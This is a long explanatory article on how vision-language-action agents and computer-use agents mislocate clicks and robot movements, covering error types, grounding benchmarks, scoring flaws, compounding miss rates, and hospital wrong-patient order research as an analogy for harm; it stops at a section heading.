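# Localization errors in vision-language-action agents and the physical harm they can cause

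## How an agent turns an instruction into a place to act

A vision-language-action (VLA) agent is a system that takes images and an instruction and outputs actions, such as clicks or robot movements. Some of these agents, called computer-use agents, operate software through screenshots, clicks and typing. Others control robots, and the learned model that produces the robot's movements is called the VLA policy. Both kinds have to match words in the instruction to a place or object in an image, a step known as grounding, and then act there. A localization error is a difference between where the agent acts and where it should have acted. Most of these errors waste a second or two, but some delete a file and a few can hurt someone.

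### Two instructions, from image to action

Suppose a user tells a computer-use agent to press Save. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko et al., 2026) describes the usual loop. At each step, a model receives the instruction, a few recent screenshots and actions, and the current screenshot, and it outputs one action. General models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are now used for this. The action is text, such as the line of code `pyautogui.click(1888, 438)`, which clicks the point 1,888 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 438 from the top. An ordinary program runs the line, the screen changes, and the loop starts again with a new screenshot.

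That line specifies the click's target only by two coordinates, with no reference to Save. When the code runs, the operating system delivers the click to whatever control occupies that pixel.

An agent with an arm might be told to "pick up the mug". One current example of such an agent is π0.7, a policy that the company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026 and described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It receives the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints, and up to four camera views, each shrunk to 448 by 448 pixels, with up to six earlier frames per camera. The prompt can also include a desired speed and a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A vision-language model of about 4 billion parameters processes these inputs, and a smaller network, the "action expert", then produces the next 50 movement commands. The commands specify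 either joint positions or gripper poses, which a standard calculation called inverse kinematics converts into joint positions. A simple controller carries out the commands, 50 per second on most of the robots, and after 15 or 25 of them a new prediction replaces the rest.

The policy doesn't have to output the mug's location explicitly. The location is only implicit in a path meant to end around the handle, which makes robot actions harder to check than clicks. Anyone can draw a proposed click on the screenshot and see whether it falls on the button, but with most robot policies an observer has to infer the intended object from the movement. *CogACT2* (November 2026) can also predict two- and three-dimensional boxes around the target object, but this output is optional.

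### Digits, bins and continuous chunks

Language models write in tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The number 1888 may be one token or four, depending on how the model's vocabulary splits numbers. The standard training loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct token, not on how far a wrong number is from the right one. If the model writes the coordinate 1888 digit by digit, an error in the last digit moves the click by at most nine pixels, while an error in the first moves it by at least a thousand, yet nothing in the loss makes the larger error count more. Robots can use written coordinates too. *LLaRA* (2024) expressed the points where an arm should pick up and put down an object as fractions of the image's width and height, in ordinary text.

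*RT-2*, the first well-known VLA policy, represented the robot's movements as text. This let Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) reuse a large vision-language model without adding any new parts to it. They described each step by the gripper's displacement along three axes, its rotation about three axes, how far the gripper extends, and a flag that ends the task. They divided each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins and assigned one token to each bin. When asked what the robot should do, the model answered with a string of integers. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and produced one to three actions per second.

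*OpenVLA* (2024) applied the same scheme to an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, which ran at about six actions per second on a single consumer graphics card. Its bins span only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training movements, so that a few extreme movements don't widen every bin. If the gripper's forward motion per step covered 10 centimetres in the training data, each bin would be about 0.4 millimetres wide. Rounding on that scale rarely matters when handling a mug, so the more serious error is choosing the wrong bin. *OpenVLA* also compared camera images of 224 by 224 pixels with images of 384 by 384, found no difference in its robot tests, and kept the smaller size because the larger one tripled training time.

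Both systems have since been superseded, mainly because generating movements token by token is slow. One remedy is to use fewer tokens. According to *SCALE* (2026), the π0-FAST model does this by applying a mathematical transform and then a text-compression method to a whole series of movements. The more common remedy is to output movements without using tokens.

That approach relies on the action chunk, a short sequence of robot movements predicted together. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the model receives its next observation. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) traces the idea to an earlier robot-learning system called ACT. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) combined it with a vision-language model and a technique called flow matching, which generates all 50 movements of a chunk at once as continuous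 numbers. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, treats π0 as the reference design for VLA models of this type.

Flow matching works as follows. During training, take a chunk from a human demonstration and a chunk of random noise of the same shape, and blend them:

blend = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × demonstration

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The network receives the blend, the value of τ, the images, the instruction and the robot's state, and learns to predict the direction of travel, which is the demonstration minus the noise. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction until it reaches a usable chunk. π0 takes ten steps and π0.7 takes five.

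Flow matching produces continuous output, which avoids rounding, and it can also handle tasks with more than one valid movement. If some demonstrators grasp a mug from the left and others from the right, a model that averaged their movements would drive the gripper into the middle. Flow matching can produce one grasp or the other. But because it starts from random noise, the same image can lead to somewhat different movements on different runs.

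Most current systems with public designs follow this pattern. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a 552-billion-parameter model from November, uses flow matching with chunks of 16 or 30 movements, and CogACT2 uses it with chunks of 30. Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November as the company's most capable VLA model. Discrete tokens are still used, but mostly in training. π0.7 trains its vision-language component to predict compressed action tokens, while the action expert produces the robot's movements.

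### Four kinds of localization error

An action can end up in the wrong place for quite different reasons, and a fix for one often does nothing for another.

| Kind | Definition | "Press Save" | "Pick up the mug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset error | The agent picks the right target and misplaces the action on it | The click falls six pixels below the Save button | The gripper's fingers strike the rim and tip the mug |
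| Wrong-target error | The agent acts accurately on the wrong object or control | The click lands in the exact centre of Send | The gripper lifts the sugar bowl cleanly |
| Missing-target error | The target is absent or hidden and the agent acts somewhere anyway | Save sits inside a closed menu and the agent clicks blank toolbar | The mug is in the dishwasher and the gripper closes on bare table |
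| Stale-view error | The location was right at the moment of the image and wrong when the action arrived | A pop-up opens after the screenshot and its Delete button receives the click | Someone slides the mug away during the reach |

Choi and colleagues illustrate the difference between an offset and a wrong target. In one of their cases, the agent aims at the right menu item but clicks just outside it. In another, it should be working on the second page of a document but clicks the thumbnail of the third. Offsets can also be large. They show two commands meant for the same slide-transition icon, at (1888, 438) and (1614, 489). The second is 274 pixels further left, and only one of the two hits the icon.

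Papers name these errors differently, which makes their published rates hard to compare. Choi and colleagues use "grounding error" only for offsets where the agent's written reasoning names the correct target. If the agent meant to hit a different target, they class the failure as a misunderstanding of the task or a misreading of the screen. Other work uses "grounding" for the choice of object. OpenVLA uses it this way when comparing two vision-language models as starting points for its policy. The two performed about equally with one object in the scene. When there were several objects and the robot had to manipulate the one named in the instruction, the better model's success rate was 35 percentage points higher. Moving accurately and choosing the correct object are evidently separate skills, and a test with only one object measures only the first.

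Some output formats give an agent no way to report that its target is missing. On robot tasks, Brohan and colleagues restricted RT-2 to valid action tokens, so it could move the arm or end the task but could not reply that it saw no mug. A flow-matching policy has the same limit because it turns noise into some movement whatever the cameras show. A computer-use agent can write text, so it could report that a button is missing, but it may not. When no visible control in a browser would create a folder, one agent in the study by Choi and colleagues pressed a keyboard shortcut that toggled the bookmarks bar.

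Because the robot executes movements in chunks, it acts on old images. Black and colleagues ran π0 without any correction within a chunk, which meant 25 movements over half a second on most robots and 16 movements over 0.8 seconds on the slower ones. Computing a chunk took another 73 milliseconds. The last movement is therefore based on an image more than half a second old, and a mug sliding at 10 centimetres per second has moved more than 5 centimetres by then. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) call this interval a visual "blind spot" in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. π0.7 is trained with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, which helps the arm move smoothly from one chunk to the next, but the policy still cannot react to anything that happens after its latest image.

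Distance from the computer adds to the delay. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced access to the company's models over the internet and mentions trouble with network connections at some early sites. Any safety check that runs between the image and the action also adds delay, so the image is older when the agent acts.

### Why size does not settle severity

Engineers usually score localization by distance, in pixels or millimetres. This is reasonable for comparing models but a poor guide to harm, because a larger error is sometimes safer than a smaller one. A gripper that misses a mug by 2 centimetres may knock hot tea into someone's lap, while one that misses by 20 centimetres closes on air. On a screen, a click far from every control does nothing, but a click a few pixels off can hit the neighbouring button.

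The risk from a localization error depends first on what lies beside the target. If an agent misses Save and clicks Print, it does little harm, but if it clicks Don't Save, it can lose the user's work. Similarly, a robot reaching for a mug may injure someone if it misses and the person's hand is beside the mug, a risk that is absent when the mug stands alone.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the act. A misplaced slide transition can be reversed with one keystroke, but a sent payment may take a week of phone calls to recover, or may never be recovered. Li and colleagues make this point about physical action in general. A filter can catch a harmful sentence after a model has written it, but they point out that there is no equivalent for a misapplied surgical tool. They add that errors compound over a long task. A grasp slightly off centre may look successful until the mug tilts on its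 way to the table.

The harm an error can cause also depends on the force or authority behind the action. Physical Intelligence lists among its users a company whose wheel loader scoops material into a dump truck at a commercial site with no operator inside the machine. Other policies from the same family fold laundry. An error of five centimetres leaves a crease in a shirt. The same error by the loader probably makes no difference to a heap of gravel, but the loader could crush a person standing in the way. On a screen, a stray click can do more harm in an administrator's account than in a guest account, even if both miss the target by the same number of pixels.

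A simple sum puts these considerations together. List the places where the action might land, and for each one multiply the probability of landing there by the harm that would result:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Suppose a click has a 2% chance of hitting Cancel, which does 1 unit of harm, and a 0.1% chance of hitting Delete All, which does 1,000. Cancel adds 0.02 to the expected harm and Delete All adds 1, fifty times as much, although the agent is twenty times less likely to hit it. The harm values depend on the setting. The probabilities have to come from the agent or from a system that monitors it, and they help only if they are roughly right.

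### The vocabulary of uncertainty

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 clicks and about 900 hit their targets, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 700 do, it is overconfident.

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct case above a random wrong one, and random scoring gives 0.5. An agent that reports 99% confidence for every correct click and 98% for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration.

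To abstain is to withhold an action because it is too likely to be wrong or harmful. The agent can then look again, ask the user or stop.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the agent acts rather than abstaining. An error rate means little without coverage, because an agent that attempts only the easiest click in a hundred can make no errors and still be useless.

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out examples to set thresholds or answer sets with a guaranteed error rate. For instance, given 99 held-out clicks with known targets, one can measure how far each prediction fell from its target and draw a circle around the next prediction, using the 90th smallest distance as the radius. The circle will contain the true target at least 90% of the time on average, provided new cases resemble the held-out ones. That condition may fail as soon as a robot moves to an unfamiliar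 kitchen.

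## Why clicks land in the wrong place, and how often

The most reliable figures on how often agents miss come from computer use, because a click is easier to check than a robot's movement and a researcher can repeat the check on a thousand screenshots.

### Scoring a click against a box

Developers of computer-use agents commonly report scores on two benchmarks, ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro. Each test item has a screenshot, a short instruction and a rectangle around the correct control. The model sees the screenshot and the instruction and answers with a point. The click counts as correct if the point lies inside the rectangle, and a miss by one pixel scores the same as a miss by the width of the screen.

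ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 high-resolution items from 23 professional applications, such as design and engineering software. Its targets cover less than 0.1% of the screen's area, according to *Section 6*, a web summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. On a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel screen, a square target of that size would be less than 92 pixels across.

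Click accuracy depends heavily on the size and density of the targets. *Seg2Click* (2026) reports that the same 9-billion-parameter model scored 94.10% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 55.22% on ScreenSpot-Pro. It missed about one click in 17 on the easier benchmark and nearly one in two on the harder one, so an accuracy figure means little without the name of the benchmark.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, appears to give the newest ScreenSpot-Pro scores for leading models. Astra scored 92.7%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3%, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. All three worked without tools, so they could not run code to crop or enlarge the picture. The Fable score comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Progress has been fast. *BiGrounder* (2026) lists GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, at 0.8%.

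Small models that anyone can download score much lower. The 4-billion-parameter model in *BiGrounder*, published in November, reached 66.6%. *GroundingPI* (2026) measured 56.86% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a widely used general model, and *GroundGUI* (2026) lists scores between 58.7% and 62.6% for four other open 8-billion-parameter models.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro score | Misses in 1,581 clicks | Reported by |
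|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | about 115 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | about 201 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | about 365 | OpenAI |
| BiGrounder-4B | 66.6% | about 528 | *BiGrounder* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.9% | about 682 | *GroundingPI* |
| Seg2Click-9B | 55.2% | about 708 | *Seg2Click* |

These scores cover only offset and wrong-target errors. Every item shows its target and the screenshot never changes, so a model cannot make the missing-target and stale-view errors that an agent on a live screen can also make.

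### Small pictures of large screens

Vision-language models accept images only up to a certain size, so the agent's software often shrinks the screenshot before passing it to the model. Suppose it reduces a screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 1,280 by 720. Each image pixel then stands for a block of nine screen pixels, and a toolbar icon 24 pixels wide shrinks to 8. The few strokes that distinguish it from the next icon may blur together. Converting the model's coordinates back to screen pixels also triples any error. If the model aims five image pixels to the left of the icon's centre, the click lands 15 screen pixels to the left, which is outside the icon.

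The model's coordinates refer to the small image, so the software has to multiply both by three to get the position on the large screen. If it skips this step, a click meant for the bottom right corner lands a third of the way across the screen and a third of the way down. A similar fault occurs when the model gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and the software treats them as pixels, or when the software crops the screenshot and doesn't add the position of the crop. Such bugs displace every click in a regular pattern, so a developer who plots a few dozen clicks should spot them. Rounding to a scale of 1,000 steps has a smaller effect, moving a click by at most two pixels on the large screen.

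Models click more accurately when they take a closer look at parts of the screen, as expected if shrinking the image causes many misses. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method that picks out promising regions and has the model inspect them again. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro by 13.9 points, to 68.7%. The gain on icons in computer-aided design programs was larger, from 14.1% to 40.6%. Large models benefit as well. *MHVF* (2026) lists a score of 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping, 11 points above what the later GPT-5.6 Sol achieved without tools. According to *Section 6*, Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.5% to 92.8% when it could run Python code. These methods provide a second attempt as well as extra pixels, so some of the gains may come from the second attempt. The screen can also change while the model takes a second look.

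### Look-alike controls

Resolution explains only part of the problem. In *BAMI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues examined 50 ScreenSpot-Pro misses by TianXi-Action-7B, an open model that scored 51.9% on the benchmark. For each miss, they reran the model 300 times with random parts of the screenshot covered to map where its answers clustered. In 27 cases, similar regions or the meaning of nearby elements misled the model. In 10, it found the target but aimed consistently to one side. In 7, it had not learned what the target looked like, and 6 fitted no pattern. Wrong-target errors outnumbered offsets by almost three to one, but 50 misses by one mid-sized model are a small basis for a general ratio.

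Zhang and colleagues trace the look-alike errors to the standard training loss, which doesn't account for how far a wrong coordinate is from the right one. This could explain why a click lands far away, but it is less clear why it would land on something that resembles the target. Their remedy, which doesn't depend on this explanation, is to have the model propose several candidates and a second model choose among them. Together with cropping, this raised the score from 51.9% to 57.8%.

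Icons are harder for models to locate than text. BiGrounder-4B found between 69% and 86% of text targets, depending on the type of software, but 37% to 62% of icons. A button marked "Export" shares a word with the instruction "export the file", but to find an icon, the model has to know what the symbol means in that particular program.

A model can also click the wrong element because its text matches the instruction. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes models that click the label "First Name" when the instruction calls for the input field below it. Many web pages link a label to its field, so clicking the label puts the cursor in the field and the agent can carry on typing. Without that link, the click does nothing, and the agent's next words go wherever the cursor was before. The paper also reports that a model can confuse the formula bar in Google Sheets with the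 browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen.

An agent can click the right control but the wrong part of it. To set a volume slider to 70%, for example, it has to click a particular point on the slider. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang et al., 2026) contains 2,209 tasks of this type, each with one box around the whole control and another around the part that produces the requested change. The eight models tested hit the control much more often than they hit the correct part, and the best reached the exact requested setting in 22.8% of cases on average. All eight models are now old, so that rate is out of date, but ScreenSpot, which uses a single box, would still count a click anywhere on the slider as correct.

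### Familiar pages in unfamiliar layouts

Testing on a fixed screenshot also doesn't show how much a model relies on a page looking as it did in training. Wang and colleagues tested this with 390 steps from saved web pages. They rendered each page in four versions: the original, one with new styling and reordered buttons, one at 70% browser zoom, and one with smaller text. For each version, they wrote a direct instruction, such as "click the Submit button", and a relational one that named a neighbour, such as "click the button above Email". They ran three 7-billion-parameter models, each with and without written reasoning before the answer.

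The wording mattered most. On the original pages, all three models did well with direct instructions and much worse with relational ones.

| Model | Direct instruction | Relational instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% |

People often give relational instructions, especially when a button has no name. UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL with extra training on about 50 billion tokens of interface data, which made it better at following direct instructions but worse at following relational ones. Written reasoning helped Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS-1.5 with relational instructions but made GTA1 worse.

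Zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Some of the resulting clicks landed where the target had been at full size, which suggests that the models had partly learned positions. Restyling hardly changed average accuracy, but it changed the result of about one click in seven. Of 4,680 paired predictions, 378 went from hit to miss and 320 from miss to hit. An agent could therefore get the same overall score on a redesigned site as on the old version and still miss a button it used to hit.

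Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by training UI-TARS-1.5 further on altered pages, adjusting only 0.042% of its parameters. Accuracy fell, and fell more with 25,000 examples than with 6,500. All three models in the study derive from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so newer and larger models may be more robust.

### Targets that the agent must first reveal

Often the target isn't visible when the agent receives an instruction. It may be further down the page, inside a closed menu or behind a pop-up. Kim, Son and Oh (2026), in *IGG*, built 601 tasks of this type in 16 imitation applications modelled on programs such as Gmail, GitHub and Spotify. The instructions name the target but not the steps needed to reach it. The agent can scroll, move the pointer, drag, wait or click, and it has eight actions to uncover the target and click it. A wrong click doesn't end the attempt.

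GPT-5.5 succeeded on 79.4% of the tasks. The best open model, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, succeeded on 31.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B on 30.8%. Fifteen people who tried a sample of 21 tasks succeeded in 94.6% of attempts. The comparison with people is approximate because they tried only that sample, and scrolling and pointer movements did not count toward their limit of eight actions.

Qwen3-VL could usually recognize the target once it was visible, but it usually failed to bring the target into view. When Kim and colleagues told the model which type of action would reveal the target, its score rose only to 33.9%. When they performed the revealing steps for it and left only the final click, its score rose to 81.9%. In 59 failed attempts where the reference solution included dragging something aside, the model never tried to drag. Training on successful examples, followed by trial and error in the applications,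 raised its score from 40.0% to 59.2% on 120 tasks held back for testing.

Missing-target errors happen when the target is off-screen and the model doesn't scroll to it. Unless the model can decline to act, it has to click something that is already visible.

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 98.1% of the tasks with a removable pop-up but on only 37.9% of those with a moving target, such as an item in a rotating carousel. People succeeded on 97.8% of the moving-target tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 135 seconds and between six and seven actions on each of these tasks, or about 21 seconds per action, so a carousel that turns every few seconds will usually have moved before the model acts.

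### A screen that changes before the click arrives

Carousels are just one obvious way a screen can change between an agent's screenshot and its click. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a gap of more than three seconds between the two. In that time a banner can load and push the page down, so a click aimed correctly at the old layout hits a different control. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) is mainly about deliberate interference with browser agents, but it also notes that ordinary page loading and third-party components routinely cause small changes to the page.

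Sometimes the button stays in place but the effect of clicking it changes. An agent may check that a price is within the user's budget, then click Buy just after the price has gone up. The coordinates are right, so a test that only checks whether the click landed inside the button's bounding box would not detect the error.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* proposes taking a second screenshot immediately before the click and cancelling the click if the screen has changed. The comparison has to ignore blinking cursors, clocks and progress bars, or the agent would cancel constantly. It also has to be quick, and the paper treats anything under half a second as acceptable. This check leaves much less time for the screen to change unnoticed, but a page can still change between the second screenshot and the click.

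### Correct clicks that benchmarks reject

Box scoring also marks some working clicks as wrong. An online shop may link a product's photo and title to the same page, while the benchmark's box surrounds only the title. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a click as correct if it has the same outcome as a click on the marked target.

A custom program measured outcomes by clicking points in a real browser and comparing the page before and after each click. It recorded whether the click led to another address, opened a window, sent data, produced a dialog box, changed the page or did nothing. It blocked navigation and any request that would alter stored data, so every click started from the same state. The program made about 1,000 clicks on each page of Gitea, a site for hosting program code, and 700 on each page of a shop built with Django Oscar. The box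 and the outcome disagreed for 17.7% of the working targets on Gitea and 31.2% in the shop. Most of these targets had a duplicate elsewhere on the page or a label that did the same thing when clicked. For a few, clicking part of the box did nothing.

They then executed the clicks of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 3,586 Gitea items and 1,147 shop items.

| Model | Gitea: box score | Gitea: outcome score | Gitea: rejected clicks that worked | Shop: box score | Shop: outcome score | Shop: rejected clicks that worked |
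|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 20.5% | 91.3% | 93.0% | 34.0% |
| GTA1-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 19.9% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7% | 81.9% | 17.6% | 90.3% | 92.3% | 29.7% |

About one in five of the clicks marked wrong on Gitea, and one in three in the shop, did what the instruction asked. These clicks were concentrated on items with duplicate elements. On 193 Gitea items where several elements matched the instruction and all led to the same result, the models scored about 30% when graded on whether the click landed in the target box, and between 91% and 100% when graded on the click's outcome.

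On another 301 Gitea items, several elements matched the instruction but did different things, and the models scored about a third by either measure. A person would often have had to guess too, because the instructions gave only the element's type and text, as in "click the link" followed by its name. Yuan and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the instructions as ordinary requests, such as going to the admin configuration page. Box scores fell by 10 to 16 points, but the share of rejected clicks that worked was still 14.3% on Gitea and 34.8% in the shop.

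Clicks can't be executed on saved screenshots, so for ScreenSpot-v2 the team judged a sample of 360 rejected clicks by eye. The clicks came from 11 models, with the model names hidden, and two independent reviewers checked 60 of them. Overall, 6.4% of the rejected clicks would have worked. The share was 14.4% on web pages and only about 1% on phone and desktop screens, where a control usually has a single place to click. It was 20.6% among the three strongest models, though with a wide margin of error (12.7% to 31.6%), and 2.9% among the weaker ones. So as models improve, more of the errors that box scoring counts on web pages are faults in the scoring.

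Crediting these clicks would raise a model's ScreenSpot-v2 score by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Published differences between models are similarly small, with a median gap of 1.15 points across 58 comparisons between a new model and the strongest earlier model of the same size. Retraining the same model with a different random seed changed the score by up to 2.6 points, and none of the 29 papers that Yuan and colleagues surveyed reported such variation. A one-point lead on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model clicks more accurately than another.

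Most of the remaining misses are real. Even when scored by outcome, the best of the three models failed on 15.7% of the Gitea items. ScreenSpot-Pro contains only desktop software, so if the 1% figure for desktop screens holds there, nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's 115 or so misses are real or reflect faulty annotations. In one faulty ScreenSpot-v2 item, for example, the instruction is to switch the temperature display to Fahrenheit, but the box surrounds Notifications.

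Outcome scoring can also be wrong. Yuan and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements by hand and found that two were false. In one, the Delete links for three different labels opened confirmation boxes that the program could not distinguish, so it treated the links as interchangeable. This kind of error is a problem for judging safety, because deleting the wrong label would count as success. The study also covers only two live websites, and none of its models is among today's strongest.

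### Fifty clicks in a row

A task on a computer can easily take 50 clicks, so even a low miss rate adds up. Suppose an agent misses 1% of its clicks and the misses are independent. The chance of completing 50 clicks without a miss is 0.99^50, or 0.605, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one miss. At Astra's ScreenSpot-Pro miss rate of 7.3%, that chance would be about 98%, though few tasks consist of 50 clicks on tiny targets in professional software.

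A miss need not spoil the task if the agent notices it. When a click on Save produces no dialog box, the next screenshot shows as much, and the agent can try again. If it notices and repairs a share r of its misses, the chance that at least one stands uncorrected after n clicks is

1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

where p is the miss rate per click. With p at 1% and n at 50, repairing half the misses lowers the chance from 39% to 22%, and repairing nine in ten lowers it to 5%. Recovery is therefore worth about as much as accuracy: an agent that misses 1% of the time and repairs nine misses in ten ends up where an agent that misses 0.1% and repairs none would be.

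Real misses are not independent, though. An agent that mistakes one icon for another will probably do so every time it sees that icon. Fewer than 39% of tasks therefore contain a miss, but those that do tend to contain several. Recovery is also harder, because the same model looking at the same image is likely to make the same choice. A retry is more likely to work if the agent changes something, such as by enlarging the region or using a keyboard shortcut. In the IGG results, GPT-5.5 still failed on about a fifth of the tasks, even though it could continue after a wrong click.

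Some clicks also cannot be undone, such as one that sends a message. Suppose the agent misses 1% of its clicks, and one miss in twenty cannot be undone. Even if the agent notices every miss and repairs all the others, each click still has a 0.05% chance of causing lasting damage. Over a 50-click task, that chance rises to about 2.5%, and only a check made before the click can lower it.

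## How a wrong click can injure someone

A wrong click can injure someone if it changes an order, setting or command that a person or machine then acts on. The best evidence of this comes from hospitals, where clinicians have long chosen patients and drugs from on-screen lists and researchers have counted how often they choose the wrong one.

### From the patient list to the bedside

Suppose a doctor tells a computer-use agent to prescribe penicillin for Maria Jones. The agent opens the patient list and clicks one row too high, on Maria Johnson. It then finds the right drug, enters the right dose and signs the order, so the hospital now has a valid prescription for the wrong person.

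Next, a pharmacist usually reviews the order, pharmacy staff supply the drug and a nurse gives it. Any of them can stop the error, but many of their checks compare the drug with the order, and here the two match. If the nurse scans Johnson's wristband, it will match the order too. The pharmacist may notice that Johnson has no infection, or is allergic to penicillin. If nobody does, Johnson may have an allergic reaction while Jones's infection goes untreated.

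A correct prescription can also lead to an error at the pharmacy. According to *Detecting Potential Medication Selection Errors During Outpatient Pharmacy Processing of Electronic Prescriptions*, outpatient pharmacy staff choose the product to dispense from options on a screen, and they sometimes type the drug in by hand and bypass the software's safety features.

### Orders that clinicians take back

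Voluntary reports once suggested that an average hospital had nine wrong-patient orders a year, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a summary of research by the physician Jason Adelman and his group. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, found far more by searching ordering records for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. The team telephoned clinicians soon after such events and confirmed 170 of 223 (76.2%) as wrong-patient orders.

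Using this method, they estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. One clinician in six had made the mistake, and one inpatient in 37 had an order placed for them that was meant for someone else. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 21.4 million orders from 2018 that found 11,537 wrong-patient sequences, or about 54 per 100,000. Some of those will have been false alarms.

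The method finds only errors that the same clinician notices and corrects, and it doesn't measure injuries. Spector and colleagues, including Adelman, argue that near misses are still worth counting because they have the same causes as harmful errors and occur up to 100 times as often.

According to the telephone interviews, interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the confirmed cases. Clicks on a neighbouring name in the patient list, which had been blamed in earlier surveys and focus groups, accounted for only 10.6%. A clinician might have one patient's record open, take a question about another patient, and enter the new order in the record already on the screen. Every click then hits the intended control, but in the wrong patient's record.

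### What reduced the errors

Adelman and colleagues tested two ways to prevent orders for the wrong patient in a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. Before ordering, some clinicians had to click to confirm the patient's name, sex and age, while others had to type the patient's initials, sex and age. Typing prevented more errors, probably because people can click through a familiar box without reading it.

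Photographs take less of a clinician's time. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield et al., 2020) compared 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department. Clinicians made 133 apparent wrong-patient errors per 100,000 orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph and 186 when it didn't. The study was not randomized, and the sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde et al., 2024) found a similar association in a children's hospital system. A later study by Adelman's team, summarized in AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, found no significant difference between a photograph in the record's banner and one in a pop-up that the clinician had to dismiss.

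Other remedies change the list or limit the number of open records. Newborns often share a first name such as "Babygirl" until their parents choose one, and one hospital replaced these placeholders with names such as "Wendysgirl", after the mother. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) reports a trial of 3,356 clinicians in which some could open only one record at a time and the rest could open up to four.

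| Remedy | Study design | Odds of a wrong-patient order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm identity | Randomized | 16% lower | Adelman and colleagues |
| Type identity before ordering | Randomized | 40% lower | Adelman and colleagues |
| One open record instead of up to four | Randomized | No significant change | *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* |
| Distinct names for newborns | Before and after | 36% lower | Columbia University |
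| Photograph, emergency department | Non-randomized | 43% lower after adjustment | Salmasian and colleagues |
| Photograph, children's hospitals | Non-randomized | 40% lower after adjustment | Rzewnicki and colleagues |

The trial of open records was a weak test of the idea because the two groups worked in much the same way. Clinicians who could have four records open had only one open in 66% of their ordering sessions.

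### The next drug on the list

Drug lists are usually alphabetical, which puts unrelated medicines side by side. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* reports cases in which doctors ordered the drug next to the intended one on the menu. One ordered methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, instead of methotrimeprazine, a sedating antipsychotic. Another ordered ethamsylate, which reduces bleeding, instead of the tuberculosis drug ethambutol. Pharmacy staff thought these mistakes would be very unlikely in a handwritten prescription.

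In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, 18 of 23 prescribers mentioned choosing the wrong item from a drop-down list. Some also blamed imprecise touch screens and software that suggests a drug after the first few letters. Pharmacists in Nebraska described new errors that came with electronic prescribing, and 46 of their 237 reports concerned drop-down menus, according to *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*. The mistake is familiar, but these figures don't give a rate per order.

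Software can narrow the choice of drug based on the condition the drug is meant to treat. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* reports a randomized user test of such a tool. Prescribers made errors in 34 of 120 orders with their usual method and in 8 of 120 with the tool. The count covers all prescribing errors, so it doesn't show how many wrong selections the tool prevented.

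### Why an agent's rate may be different

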